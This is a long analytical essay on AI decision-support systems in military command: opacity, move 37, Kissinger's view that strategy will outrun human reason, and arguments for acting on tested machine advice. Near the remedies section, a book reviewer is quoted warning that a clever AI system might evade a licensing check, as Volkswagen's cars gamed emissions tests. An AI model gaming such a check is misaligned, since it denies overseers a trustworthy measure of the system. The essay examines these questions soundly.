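# Opaque machine strategy and human accountability in war

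## How machines advise commanders, and what it means to answer for a decision

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse situations, pick out targets and draft plans, usually on the understanding that an officer decides whether to act. This assumes the officer can judge the advice. Suppose a commander receives a plan from a system that has usually been right, but neither she nor her staff can work out why the plan should succeed. People will die if she approves it, and others may die if she refuses. Can she justify her decision, and who must account for the deaths that follow?

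Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a fictional case in an American command post in Europe. A system that has performed without apparent fault for a week detects a drone swarm over the Baltics and recommends lethal counter-fire, with 98.7 per cent confidence. Jamming stops the duty officer from checking with troops on the ground. A newly arrived colleague remarks that the system was "almost always right during training events". The officer suspects a trap meant to make NATO fire first, and a timer gives her sixty seconds. The story ends before she decides. It is not evidence of how such systems behave, but it isolates the difficulty of deciding whether to trust a system with a good record when there is no way to check its advice in a particular case.

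### Tactics, operations and strategy

How much a commander needs to understand depends partly on what kind of decision she faces. Tactics concerns how to win one fight. Strategy is the choice of how to use force and threats to reach a political aim. At the operational level, between the two, commanders arrange battles into campaigns. The U.S. Army's field manual FM 3-0 (2022) divides strategy into a national level, where governments set goals, and a theater level, where regional commanders pursue them. According to the manual, tactical operations break down into disconnected actions without the higher levels.

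The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026) recounts, for another purpose, a useful example from Normandy in June 1944. The 9th Infantry Division's seizure of bridgeheads over the Douve River on 16 June was a tactical success. Two days later the division reached the far coast and cut off the German forces in the Cotentin peninsula, and by 27 June its corps had taken the port of Cherbourg. That sequence belongs to the operational level. The decision to invade France to force Germany's defeat was strategy. An officer at the river could see within hours whether the crossing had worked, but nobody could check the strategic choice so quickly.

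### From information to an order

A commander's staff gathers information, works out options and writes the orders. The U.S. Army does this through the military decision-making process, which has seven steps and remains the main planning process for its divisions. *Integration of AI into Tactical Planning Process* describes NATO's tactical planning steps, which follow much the same order. The steps for planning whole campaigns in the U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook* do too.

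Decision-support systems, which analyse information and recommend targets or plans while a person formally decides, date from the 1970s. Early ones relied on intricate decision trees, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues recount in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), and developers gradually built more expert knowledge into the branches. The same paper places such systems within the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop of the American air force colonel John Boyd. They sort intelligence and assemble a picture of the situation in the first two phases, then generate and rank options in the third. Programs can now attempt more of each planning step.

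The process begins when a headquarters receives a mission from above and warns its subordinate units. The staff then conducts mission analysis, working out what the order requires, what resources are available, how enemy, terrain and civilians may affect the task, and what it must assume. Three captains from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe using AI for both steps during a training exercise. One tool extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order, and the brigade published a full warning order within an hour. In a staff-college experiment reported in Small Wars Journal, language models were also useful for the text-heavy parts of mission analysis, though people still had to check realism and make the final judgement.

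The third step is to develop courses of action, the proposed plans that a staff puts before a commander to accept, change or reject. The brigade kept AI out of this step. Its plans officer worked out the options over a map with the commander and the operations officer. Other projects aim to use AI here. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, examines COA-GPT, an experimental system at the U.S. Army's research laboratory. Staff give a language model military doctrine and the mission details, as text and images, and within seconds it returns a course of action that they can correct. COA-GPT can generate dozens of options, while a human staff usually has time for two or three.

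In the fourth and fifth steps, the staff wargames each option against likely enemy reactions and compares the results. COA-GPT's counterpart is a simulation that yields three figures: friendly losses, enemy losses and a total score. The score rises by ten for destroying an enemy force or seizing key terrain and falls by ten when a friendly unit is lost or retreats. Gallitelli, an Italian army major, objects that these figures leave out civilian harm, legitimacy and the will of the population, and compares them to the American body counts in Vietnam. The objection seems right. The score measures only the fight, and people still have to connect the fight to a political aim.

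The commander then chooses, and the staff turns the choice into orders. In the brigade's exercise, the plans officer talked through the operation for twenty minutes, and half an hour later an AI tool had produced a first draft of the order from the transcript. The brigade completed three full orders this way, each in about twenty-three hours. Section chiefs caught invented control measures, wrong unit names, and travel times off by thirty to sixty minutes. These errors were serious, but officers who already knew the plan could recognise them.

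Developers are building advisory systems for increasingly high levels of war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists Thunderforge, a language-model platform from Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, which the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific have piloted for wargaming and theater-level planning. Language models also run inside the Maven Smart System, which American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran.

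Existing doctrine already addresses how well a commander should understand a plan, whoever wrote it. Under the U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a guide for staff officers, accepting risk is a function of command, and commanders must be able to explain to their superiors and to civilian leaders where the risks come from and how they weighed them. Staffs must also record the reasoning behind a plan, because they need it to choose how to judge whether the plan is working. The guide also warns that an unstated assumption may be more dangerous than a stated one that proves false. If a plan comes without intelligible reasons, the commander cannot explain the risk, the staff does not know what to measure, and the assumptions stay hidden.

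### Written rules and trained networks

A decision tree shows the reasons for its result. For example, one rule might be to look for a ford if a bridge cannot carry tanks, and the next to reject the route if there is no ford within ten kilometres. An officer who doubts the result can trace the branches back and find the rule she disagrees with.

A neural network has no such branches. It consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed curve:

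output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is the curve. Engineers choose the layout and the training method, but a program sets the weights during training. It compares the network's output with the desired one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. The engineers can print out every weight afterwards, but they cannot simply look up the one that means "the bridge is too weak", because whatever the network has learned about bridges is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes. The problem arises partly because the curves make the relation between input and output non-linear, which is the cause Gallitelli gives. The network's size matters at least as much, since anyone who knows some algebra can read a short non-linear formula.

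Self-play trains a system by having it play against copies of itself, without human examples. The system starts with more or less random moves. After each game, the training program makes the winner's choices a little more likely and the loser's a little less likely, and over millions of games the system learns to play well. Wood and colleagues note that systems trained on millions of simulated games can find strategies that no human would have had time to discover, and that the same training can make them unpredictable and impossible to explain. But the method needs a simulator and a definition of winning, and neither exists ready-made for war. Wilcox and Metcalf similarly object that systems trained in simulations built on poor data will learn the wrong lessons.

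Large language models learn how words and ideas relate by predicting the next fragment of a passage across an enormous body of writing. Given a description of a situation and some doctrine, such a model can write a plan in correct military form and a justification for it. The justification can read well without being faithful, meaning that it matches what actually produced the plan.

"AI" covers very different systems, and Wood and colleagues warn that a criticism of one may not apply to another. A tool that formats an officer's spoken plan raises few of the problems that a tool for devising strategy would.

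### Two kinds of opacity

People can fail to understand machine advice in two ways. The first is opacity of process, which means that they cannot follow how the machine reached its result. Suppose a network labels a building as an enemy headquarters. Everyone knows what the label means and why it would matter, but no one can trace how the network got from the image to the label. The officer in Wilcox and Metcalf's story faces this kind of opacity, since she knows the purpose of shooting down the drones.

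Opacity of significance means that people can understand what a recommendation says but cannot see what it is meant to achieve or why it matters. For example, a system might advise a navy to withdraw two frigates from a strait and its government to reopen a trade office a month later. The staff would understand both steps and could carry them out, but nobody could say how they serve the war's aim.

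Either kind of opacity can occur without the other. Chess programmers have built complete tables of perfect play for endings with few pieces, using a simple exhaustive search that anyone can inspect, yet strong players still cannot explain the point of some of the winning moves. So a method for looking inside a network might remove the first kind of opacity without reducing the second.

Opacity, as meant here, excludes secrecy and lack of training, which are common in armed forces and can also hide who decided what, but have known remedies. If a company or ministry withholds a program's rules, someone still understands them, and disclosure would solve the problem. An officer who misreads a display because she is untrained could learn to use it in a week's course.

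### Responsibility, accountability and blame

Moral agency is the capacity to act for reasons one understands, and so to deserve praise or blame for the act. Adults normally have it, but a landmine does not, even though it can kill. A person is responsible for an outcome when it traces back to her decision or to a duty she held, and blameworthy when she deserves blame for it. Accountability is the duty to give reasons for a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to face consequences if those reasons are inadequate.

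A person can be responsible, accountable or blameworthy for a decision without being all three. Suppose a colonel orders a strike on a house because an informant, carefully vetted by her staff, reports a weapons store there. The informant lied to settle a feud, and the strike kills a family. The colonel is responsible because the strike was her decision, and accountable because investigators may demand her reasons. If her checks were as thorough as anyone could ask, she is probably not blameworthy. The informant is blameworthy, but he may have fled to a place where nobody can hold him accountable. A general who took over the command the following week may have to explain the strike to a parliamentary committee, and is accountable for it despite having had no part in the decision.

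Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what she was doing and what would likely result. The control condition is that the act was up to her, so that she could have done otherwise. Both go back at least to Aristotle, who held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that acts done under force or through ignorance are not voluntary. But ignorance does not always excuse a person. If the colonel had skipped the checks to save time, she would have been at fault for not knowing.

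If a machine takes the informant's place, the knowledge condition becomes hard to apply, because people disagree about what the colonel needs to know. It might be enough to know that the system has been right in nearly all of its past cases, or she might need to know why it picked this house. The control condition also becomes harder to meet. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, describes how AI filters information and ranks options before a commander sees them. Many forces keep a human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until a person approves. This guarantees a moment of choice, but the person may have little room to choose if the screen shows one option and a timer is running. Annett maintains that none of this makes human commanders less accountable, but offers little argument for the claim.

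There are four views on this. One is that strategy is moving beyond human reason, so commanders will eventually carry out plans they cannot understand. Another is that commanders should act on a machine's advice even though they may not understand it, provided it has a strong enough record in testing. Critics of such reliance argue that opaque decisions to kill create a responsibility gap, in which blame seems due for a harm but no one meets the conditions for bearing it. Many serving officers hold instead that command remains a human task, and that whoever gives an order is accountable for it, even if software helped write it.

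## The view that strategy is moving beyond human reason

Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state from 1973 to 1977, spent his last years arguing that machines would reach conclusions about war that people could use but not understand. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), he recalled that he came to the subject by accident, when he tried to avoid a conference session on AI and Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, urged him back into the room. The session's speaker described a program that would soon challenge the world's best Go players.

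In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay for The Atlantic, Kissinger (2018) imagined machines that learn by their own methods and apply what they learn to "ends for which there may be no category of human understanding". He wondered whether humanity might share the fate of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not understand. He argued that algorithms interpret data mathematically without explaining the underlying reality, so the world becomes both more transparent and more mysterious. Babylonian astronomers long ago predicted eclipses without a physical account of their cause, but Kissinger feared that prediction without explanation would spread to decisions that people had always made by reasoning.

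### Move 37

The Go program was AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board. DeepMind's paper *AlphaGo* describes two neural networks, one that selects moves and one that predicts the winner. The program learned from expert human games and then from games against itself, and it searched ahead during play. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean with 18 world titles.

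In the second game, Lee put a white stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo replied with move 37, a black stone diagonally next to Lee's, on the fifth line. Players call this a shoulder hit. On the fifth line it looked like it gave away far too much, because it let Lee take a wide strip of safe territory along the edge in return for influence over the centre that might prove useless. According to Google, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play there. It played there anyway because its search rated the move above the alternatives.

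Professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake, and Lee spent an unusually long time on his reply. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it, and he calls the move decisive. But An Younggil, a professional who reviewed the game, admired Lee's reply and thought the lead changed hands several times afterwards. Lee resigned the game, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

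Lee won only the fourth game, which was decided by his own move 78. AlphaGo had given that move odds of 1 in 10,000 too. The figure measures how far a move departs from human habit, and a person can depart just as far. Move 37 did not stay mysterious either. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months before Lee, says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that the move contradicted all conventional teaching, but that the program's style also freed human players from tradition. Much of AlphaGo's odd play is simple to explain, because the program maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. It would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by twenty. Defenders of tested machine advice draw a more hopeful lesson from move 37.

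### From the game to war

*The Age of AI* (2021), by Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, extended the worry from games to science and war. Sutherlin (2023), reviewing the book, identifies its central question as whether humans and AI approach the same reality from different standpoints, with complementary strengths, or perceive two "partially overlapping realities", one worked out through human reason and the other through algorithms. A military staff could hope to translate a machine's strategy into human terms if both perceive the same reality, but some strategies might have no translation if they don't.

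One of the book's examples is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers at MIT found with neural networks. One network generated candidates from about 100 million compounds, and another graded how much they differed from existing antibiotics. The researchers could not read how the network had picked halicin, but they found that it kills bacteria by disrupting the gradient of charge and acidity across the cell membrane. Kissinger therefore overstated the mystery when he said in the 2021 lecture that the scientists knew the drug worked but not why. The researchers could also test halicin on bacteria and mice, but nobody can test a war in this way.

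The book's positions on lethal decisions are in tension. *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, notes an early passage in which commanders might defer to an AI that would sacrifice some citizens to save more. The book adds that failing to use an AI that outperforms people may come to seem "perverse or even negligent". Yet *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, by Gardels, quotes the book as insisting that in a crisis "human beings must bear final responsibility for whether advanced weapons are deployed". The book does not explain how a leader could bear that responsibility if it would be negligent to overrule the machine.

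The same three authors published *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* in The Wall Street Journal in 2023. The essay argues that Enlightenment science advanced in steps that others could test and teach, whereas AI supplies the result without the steps and so adds to human knowledge but not to human understanding. It suggests that as machines improve, "something akin to strategy may emerge", and that future leaders may learn strategy from machines instead of people. It also questions the usual assumption that the machines' strategies would serve human purposes.

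Kissinger finished his last book, *Genesis* (2024), shortly before he died at the age of 100. He wrote it with Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft. *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by the same three (Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie, 2024), is more hopeful than Kissinger's first. The three suggest that AI might bring objectivity to strategy, because it feels neither fear nor favour, and that machines might even settle disputes by dividing territory without a war. But machines also feel no pain, so they might fight on without restraint, just as a chess program that had never learned how the game ends could play to the last pawn. The three call human subjectivity essential to the responsible use of force. Yet they expect people to accept a machine's impartiality more readily in security than in other fields, much as a divorcing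 couple accepts a mediator, and then to find it hard to admit how much power they have given away.

### Military writers on non-human strategy

In *The Singleton Paradox* (2023), the American military theorist Ben Zweibelson goes further. He notes that people devised every existing theory of war. A machine might form different concepts, and people might fail to grasp them, either because the concepts demand more intelligence than people have or because they come from a nonhuman way of thinking. He borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level of human organisation, and asks what people in the loop would still contribute if a machine filled that role. In the companion article, *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, he describes people moving from in the loop to on the loop, where they monitor the machine and can interrupt it, and then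 off the loop. War might become "alien or incomprehensible" to people. He offered this as speculation and placed it decades or even centuries away, though AI has since advanced faster than he expected.

Mike Martin, a former British army officer, gives a more specific reason in *How to Fight a War* (2023). Bluff and deception work because commanders share the same emotions, and a ruse may play on the opposing general's pride. An AI commander whose only goal was to win would lack those emotions, so its strategy would differ. The argument applies better to a self-play system than to a language model, which learns about pride and fear from human writing. As long as human governments decide when to surrender, any machine fighting them must also account for human psychology.

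Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, agrees that the revolutionary change is for non-human minds to make decisions in war. In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, he expected machines to take over many tactical choices and perhaps the operational task of linking them. He thought strategy would need people for the rest of his lifetime, because it depends on what the enemy intends, how hard each side will fight, and what one's own side wants. He said there must be a "firebreak" somewhere between the operational and strategic levels, but that its position was unclear. His point about what one's own side wants seems the most durable. A machine might come to estimate an enemy's resolve better than any staff, but a country's political aim is not a fact that a machine could discover.

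Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, focuses on scale and speed. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), he observes that military squads usually have seven to fourteen soldiers because of the limits of human cognition. An AI system without those limits could coordinate thousands of drones, each moving independently. He cites Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's command college, who foresees a "singularity" at which combat becomes too fast for the human brain and people must hand over most decisions. Scharre warns that people might still choose to start a war but lose the ability to limit or end it. He thought this unlikely in the near or medium term. Officers might understand every drone's move in a slow replay, so his scenario does not depend on the strategy being strange.

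### The argument step by step

None of these writers sets the argument out formally, but it can be reconstructed as follows:

1. AI gives people results that they can use but cannot explain, which is knowledge without understanding.
2. As AI improves, these results will include strategies.
3. Some of the strategies will be better than any that people could devise, and people will be unable to understand them.
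4. States that reject such strategies risk losing to states that adopt them, so leaders will adopt them.
5. A leader who orders killing under a strategy she cannot understand does not act for reasons she understands.
6. Moral agency requires such reasons, so people lose their moral agency over the use of force.

"Unable to understand" can mean three things. A plan may be unfamiliar, as move 37 was, so experts reject it at first and learn from it later. It may be too long to follow. For example, a staff could check any single link in a plan with four thousand linked loans, patrols and shipments, but could not grasp the whole before the deadline. Or the plan may fit no human concept, so that people could read every line, with unlimited time and patient teaching, and still not see its purpose.

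Steps 1 and 2 require only that machines produce unfamiliar results, as AlphaGo already did in Go. Step 4 also requires only this, because a state can benefit from surprising its enemy even if its own staff later work out why the surprise succeeded. Step 3 requires more, because people can come to understand an unfamiliar plan. It holds only if some winning plans are too long for people to follow or fit no human concept.

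Steps 5 and 6 also depend on one of those stronger claims. If a plan is merely too long, the leader's loss is partial, because with more weeks her staff could check more of it and perhaps find an accurate summary. If no concept fits the plan, more time would not help and the loss would be permanent. Kissinger's line about missing categories and Zweibelson's about incomprehensible war both point to this strongest claim, but the examples do not establish it. People studied move 37 and absorbed it. Even the Incas adapted, and by 1536 they were fighting the Spanish with captured horses and weapons, although they still lost. Later work in games and mathematics offers harder tests of the claim.

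However, experts in a war might have only an hour to study a plan that would take them a year to understand. Such plans would therefore cause serious trouble in practice even if only the weaker claims are true.

### Why deterrence suffers

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack by threatening to impose a cost. In a simple model, the rival holds back when

p × C > G + q × L

Here G is what a side would gain by attacking, C is the cost of retaliation, and p is the chance of suffering it. L is what that side would lose if it held back and the other struck first, and q is the chance of that. Threats work by raising p, and reassurance works by lowering q. Each side therefore has to judge what the other can do and what it intends.

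Nuclear weapons were much easier to measure than software because, as Kissinger said in 2021, they were large and could be counted. In a passage quoted by Gardels, *The Age of AI* asks when superiority stops mattering and what degree of inferiority would matter in a crisis. Kissinger and Allison, in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, ask whether AI could erode nuclear deterrents altogether. Kissinger and colleagues also expect companies and governments to stop publishing their research, or to publish misleading work, but such secrecy would not in itself put the research beyond human reason.

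Opaque strategy would cause trouble even if both sides showed each other their files. In the earlier example of a navy that withdraws two frigates on a system's advice, the rival has to decide whether the withdrawal is a concession or the start of an attack. If the navy's own staff do not know which it is, the government's ambassador cannot give an honest answer. The government also cannot credibly promise to stop if the rival stops, because it does not know what the system will recommend next. Each side then has reason to put q higher.

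Payne described a war game at RAND, an American research institute, in which people played both sides, without computers as far as he knew, and were told to imagine that each side had autonomous systems at the strategic level. Players assumed that the enemy's system was more willing to escalate, felt pressure to act first, and moved quickly towards war. One tabletop exercise is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. However, the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a threat may gain force when the side making it does not fully control what happens next. An opaque system might frighten a rival into caution by raising p, but it would probably raise q as well, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

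### The remedies

In their 2023 essay in The Wall Street Journal, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher call for rigorous training and a great deal of practice so that people learn to interrogate AI instead of merely asking it to justify its answers. They also want societies to decide which questions to reserve for human thought, but do not list any. *The Age of AI* names one, the use of advanced weapons in a crisis, and urges rival powers to agree on ways to lengthen decision time when tension is high. Schmidt explained in the 2021 lecture that an active cyberwar may leave people no time to decide, and that a computer that misread a warning could start a war. He added that no diplomatic talks about this were under way.

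These proposals would help with some kinds of incomprehension more than others. Questioning could make an unfamiliar plan familiar, for instance if the staff asked what would happen if the frigates stayed. Extra time would help with a plan that is too long to follow. Neither would help if no human concept fitted the plan, and leaders would then have to choose between refusing and obeying. Schmidt favours refusal in at least one case. Eliason (2023), in *Executive Summary*, quotes him as saying that if machines begin to communicate in a language that people do not understand, "we pull the plug on them". A state at war would find that hard to do while its enemy's machines kept running.

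Reviewers found the book's proposals thin. Sutherlin, a political scientist, quotes its call for governments, universities and companies to set limits on AI and asks, "How?" The reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology complains that the authors propose licensing AI systems instead of addressing the debate over how to validate results that nobody can replicate. The reviewer objects that a clever system might evade a licensing check, as Volkswagen's cars did when they met emissions limits only under test. Glenn (2023), in *Book Review*, is kinder and thinks the implications for national security deserve attention, though the book offers little new to readers who know AI.

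The complaint is most serious for the decisions that the paper would reserve for people. A treaty could allow only a president to release certain weapons. If she has to rely on a machine to assess what the enemy is doing and predict what each option would lead to, she still makes the choice but has no independent way to judge it.

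## The view that commanders should act on tested advice they cannot follow

A commander who cannot independently judge a machine's advice might still have good grounds for acting on it, much as a passenger boards an aircraft without understanding its engines. Thomas Simpson, a philosopher at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, defends a version of this view in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* (2024). He thinks commanders may even have a duty to carry out plans that look wrong to them. Responsibility for the results would then pass from the commander to the institutions that tested and authorised the system.

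### Unpredictable brilliance

Simpson says AlphaGo's move 37 showed "unpredictable brilliance", by which he means a choice that proves decisive although hardly any human would have made it. He thinks the experts watching would probably have rejected the move if a machine had merely recommended it to them.

Simpson gives several reasons why machines behave like this. They practise far more than any person can, they may pursue a single goal, and they have neither a soldier's fear of death nor the appetite for risk found in elite units. In a series of simulated dogfights that an AI pilot won 5–0, the program favoured head-on gun attacks. Human pilots avoid these attacks, and their training rules forbid them, because a pilot has only a split second to aim before swerving to avoid a crash. Pilots could still see why the attack worked, so a tactic can be surprising without being opaque. Simpson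 thinks machine reasoning becomes truly "alien" only when nobody can inspect the algorithms behind it.

Advice that matches what the staff would have chosen adds little. Surprising advice may exploit a mistake in the enemy's dispositions and catch him unprepared, so Simpson expects the greatest advantage to come from plans that no human commander would choose. An army that followed its system only when its officers agreed would give up most of that advantage. However, most plans that no competent officer would choose are bad, so a plan's strangeness is no evidence in its favour. The commander needs some other reason to trust it, and Simpson thinks only the system's general record can provide one.

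### The tank in the town

In Simpson's main example, a system advises a commander to send a tank into a town where she would normally send infantry on foot. Tanks are vulnerable among buildings because enemy foot soldiers can get close to them. Simpson attributes a significant share of Russia's casualties in the first year of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine to officers who ignored rules like this about where to use armour.

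The commander can see the recommendation, the rule it breaks, and the system's track record. She cannot see the system's estimates that enemy infantry are extremely unlikely to be in the nearby streets and that a tank is fast and powerful enough to dislodge the enemy from positions they are still preparing across the town. From those positions, the enemy could deny her a crucial bridge.

If someone told her these two things, she would understand the plan at once. The example involves no idea that humans cannot understand, and Simpson's argument does not need one. It requires only that the reasons be unavailable to her when she has to decide. This makes his case easier to defend than Kissinger's, which depended on strategies that people could not understand at all.

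Following the advice puts two things at risk. The mission may fail because the tank is in the wrong place, and the crew may die. Suppose the usual plan would expose thirty infantrymen to a 1 in 50 chance of death each, while the tank plan exposes a crew of four to a chance of 1 in 10 each:

usual plan: 30 × 1/50 = 0.6 expected deaths

tank plan: 4 × 1/10 = 0.4 expected deaths

The tank plan is better overall, but each crew member faces five times the risk that each infantryman would have faced. Simpson argues that almost any plan outside the normal human range will similarly shift risk from some soldiers to others who may never learn of it.

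A real commander would not have these figures. By definition, a surprising plan looks riskier to the staff than the plans they would have made. Simpson says that nobody can know beforehand whether it really is riskier, and that nobody can know afterwards either, because the staff's plan was never tried. Training with the system would give the commander a record of its performance, but exercises do not pit her against the actual enemy, who will also adapt as the war continues. She would therefore have to decide repeatedly whether to trust the system.

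### From the commander to the institution

Simpson questions the common view that a decision-support system is reassuring because it keeps a human in the loop. He imagines a successor to Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The new gun must engage 1,000 targets within five seconds, none of them more than 500 metres away, and it fires only while an operator holds down a button. She has an average of five thousandths of a second per target, so she formally approves every shot but cannot judge any of them. In practice she is hardly more responsible than if the gun had fired without her. Simpson doubts that she is responsible for a mistaken shot in the way that would justify holding her liable, and he says a military that used her to avoid corporate responsibility would be exploiting her.

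He thinks opacity affects the commander in the same way that speed affects the operator. The commander has only the system's general reliability to guide her, and the people who procured and tested the system were responsible for establishing that reliability. The comparison is imperfect because the commander lacks knowledge but still controls the decision. She can reject the tank plan, ask for another or wait an hour, whereas the operator cannot pick out one target and spare it.

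Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, had already worked out how responsibility might be shared in such cases. Every engineered system has a "tolerance level", which is how reliable it ought to be given its cost, its value and who bears the risk. If a bridge collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is to blame. If the builders put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because building it to withstand one would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

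For weapons, public authorities must set and enforce the tolerance level, engineers must build to it, and commanders must stay within the permitted uses. If they all do, a machine may still kill someone by mistake without anyone being blameworthy. Simpson and Müller call this a blameworthiness gap and accept it only if the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would and that risk is as low as the technology allows.

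Simpson applies the same scheme to military advice. A commander who uses an authorised system as directed is not to blame if the tank burns, and responsibility rests mainly with the people or body that authorised and regulate the system. The commander also earns no praise if the tank takes the bridge. Simpson expects a "post-heroic" era in which leadership survives only at the lowest tactical levels, where soldiers still have to overcome fear.

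He also absolves commanders who act on ordinary advice, the kind a human staff might have given, which is harder to accept. A commander can assess an ordinary plan on its merits. If she notices that it routes a convoy over a bridge her engineers blew up yesterday, a ministry's approval of the software does not excuse her for saying nothing.

### Why a commander is not a patient

Doctors face a similar problem when software recommends a treatment without giving a reason they can understand. Some writers on medical ethics object that such advice undermines trust between doctor and patient and keeps them from deciding together, even when it leads to better results. Simpson accepts that this may justify limits in medicine. The patient bears the risk, so she may choose a treatment she understands even if it gives her a worse chance of recovery.

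A commander who refuses a system's better plan because nobody can explain it is risking other people's lives for the sake of an explanation. Her soldiers accepted a high level of personal risk when they joined, and they must follow her orders. In return, she must expose them only to the risk the campaign requires. Simpson concludes that she must not sacrifice better results for "softer" values such as being able to explain her decision. If her military knows that the system's plan would serve her objective better, with less risk to her soldiers and to civilians, she has "a duty to comply".

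This is a good answer to a commander who wants an explanation only for her own peace of mind, but explanations also help people find mistakes. If the commander knew that the tank plan assumed empty streets, she could send a patrol to check, which might save the crew. Simpson could reply that the military should test whether officers who question the system do better than officers who comply. That would be reasonable, but it would make explanation a possible way to save lives as well as a value to weigh against them.

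The argument from consent also doesn't cover the town's residents, who never enlisted. Simpson and Müller discuss an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 40 people out of a population of 20 million can expect to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11 but raises the risk to one million people fivefold. They treat the second policy as objectionable, despite its lower total, because the people put in greater danger have no reason of their own to accept it. By that standard, a system that won battles and saved soldiers by endangering civilians would be impermissible. A record of victories and friendly losses, such as the one COA-GPT's simulation produces, would not show the danger to civilians.

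### Alien oracles

Andrew Hill, who holds a chair in management at the U.S. Army War College, and Dustin Blair, chief of fires at Army Cyber Command, take a similar view. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair 2025) says more than Simpson does about how a military could justify its trust.

Hill and Blair base their case on three principles. The first is that advanced systems will have "strategic acuity", meaning that their judgement will far surpass that of humans in some complex domains. The second is that the more creative a system's advice is, the less commanders will understand it at first. The third is that such systems will be unable to convey their full reasons to people in time for a decision. Hill and Blair compare giving a plausible but unfaithful explanation to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents. They conclude that commanders will have to act on advice they do not understand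 or risk losing to an enemy who acts on such advice.

Supporters of this view propose two checks, borrowed from field artillery, in place of explanation. In "calibration by consensus", several independently built systems work on the same problem, perhaps with different algorithms or training data, and people trust a plan more if the results agree. Artillery units likewise fire only when separate calculations of the aim match within a set tolerance. "Calibration by disagreement" treats a mismatch as a warning. If the results differ, people would look for biased data or odd behaviour in the models before acting on the advice. Gunners similarly expect their first shells to miss and correct their aim by observing the error.

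The analogy with artillery fails in a few ways. The aim of a gun has one correct solution, but there may be several good ways to fight a campaign, so the systems could disagree without any of them being wrong. Other systems are also least likely to produce a plan that is brilliant and unusual, so requiring consensus could filter out the advice that Simpson values most. An army could reduce this problem by asking the other systems to grade the plan instead of devising their own. Using disagreement as a check also sends the hardest cases to people, who will struggle to understand them according to Hill and Blair's own principles. A staff comparing three plans can see only how far they differ, without the evidence a gunner gets from seeing where the shell landed.

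### Sherman and Grant

Hill and Blair open with a story from the American Civil War. In 1863 the Union general Ulysses S. Grant decided to take his army across the Mississippi, leave his supply lines behind, and attack the Confederate fortress of Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman predicted disaster but did his part, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair compare a commander with a brilliant but baffling machine to Sherman, who trusted Grant.

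But Sherman was not baffled by Grant's plan. In *The Memoirs of General Ulysses S. Grant*, Grant recalls that Sherman asked to see him alone and warned him that he was walking into a position an enemy would gladly spend a year manoeuvring him into. Sherman argued that an army should advance from a guarded base of supplies, and proposed returning to Memphis and advancing along the railway. Grant replied that the last election had gone against the war and volunteering had ceased in most of the North. He said a retreat to Memphis would discourage the public so much that there would be neither men nor supplies for the bases. Sherman then set out his plan in a letter to Grant's adjutant, which Grant read but never answered.

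Grant wrote this long afterwards, partly to protect Sherman's reputation, and he may have tidied his account of the conversation. Still, the plan was clearly open to inspection. Sherman says in *Memoirs of General William T. Sherman* (1875) that he kept many of Grant's handwritten notes, which set out the routes of march and even the amounts of food and tools to carry.

Sherman understood the purpose of Grant's plan and the reasoning behind it, but he disagreed with it. Grant explained this highly creative plan in a few sentences, so Vicksburg is a counterexample to the principle that creative plans are hard to understand. It does support the weaker claim that a subordinate may reasonably carry out a plan he thinks mistaken if he trusts the person who made it. However, that trust would have given Sherman the same reason to carry out the failed assault on Vicksburg's defences on 22 May.

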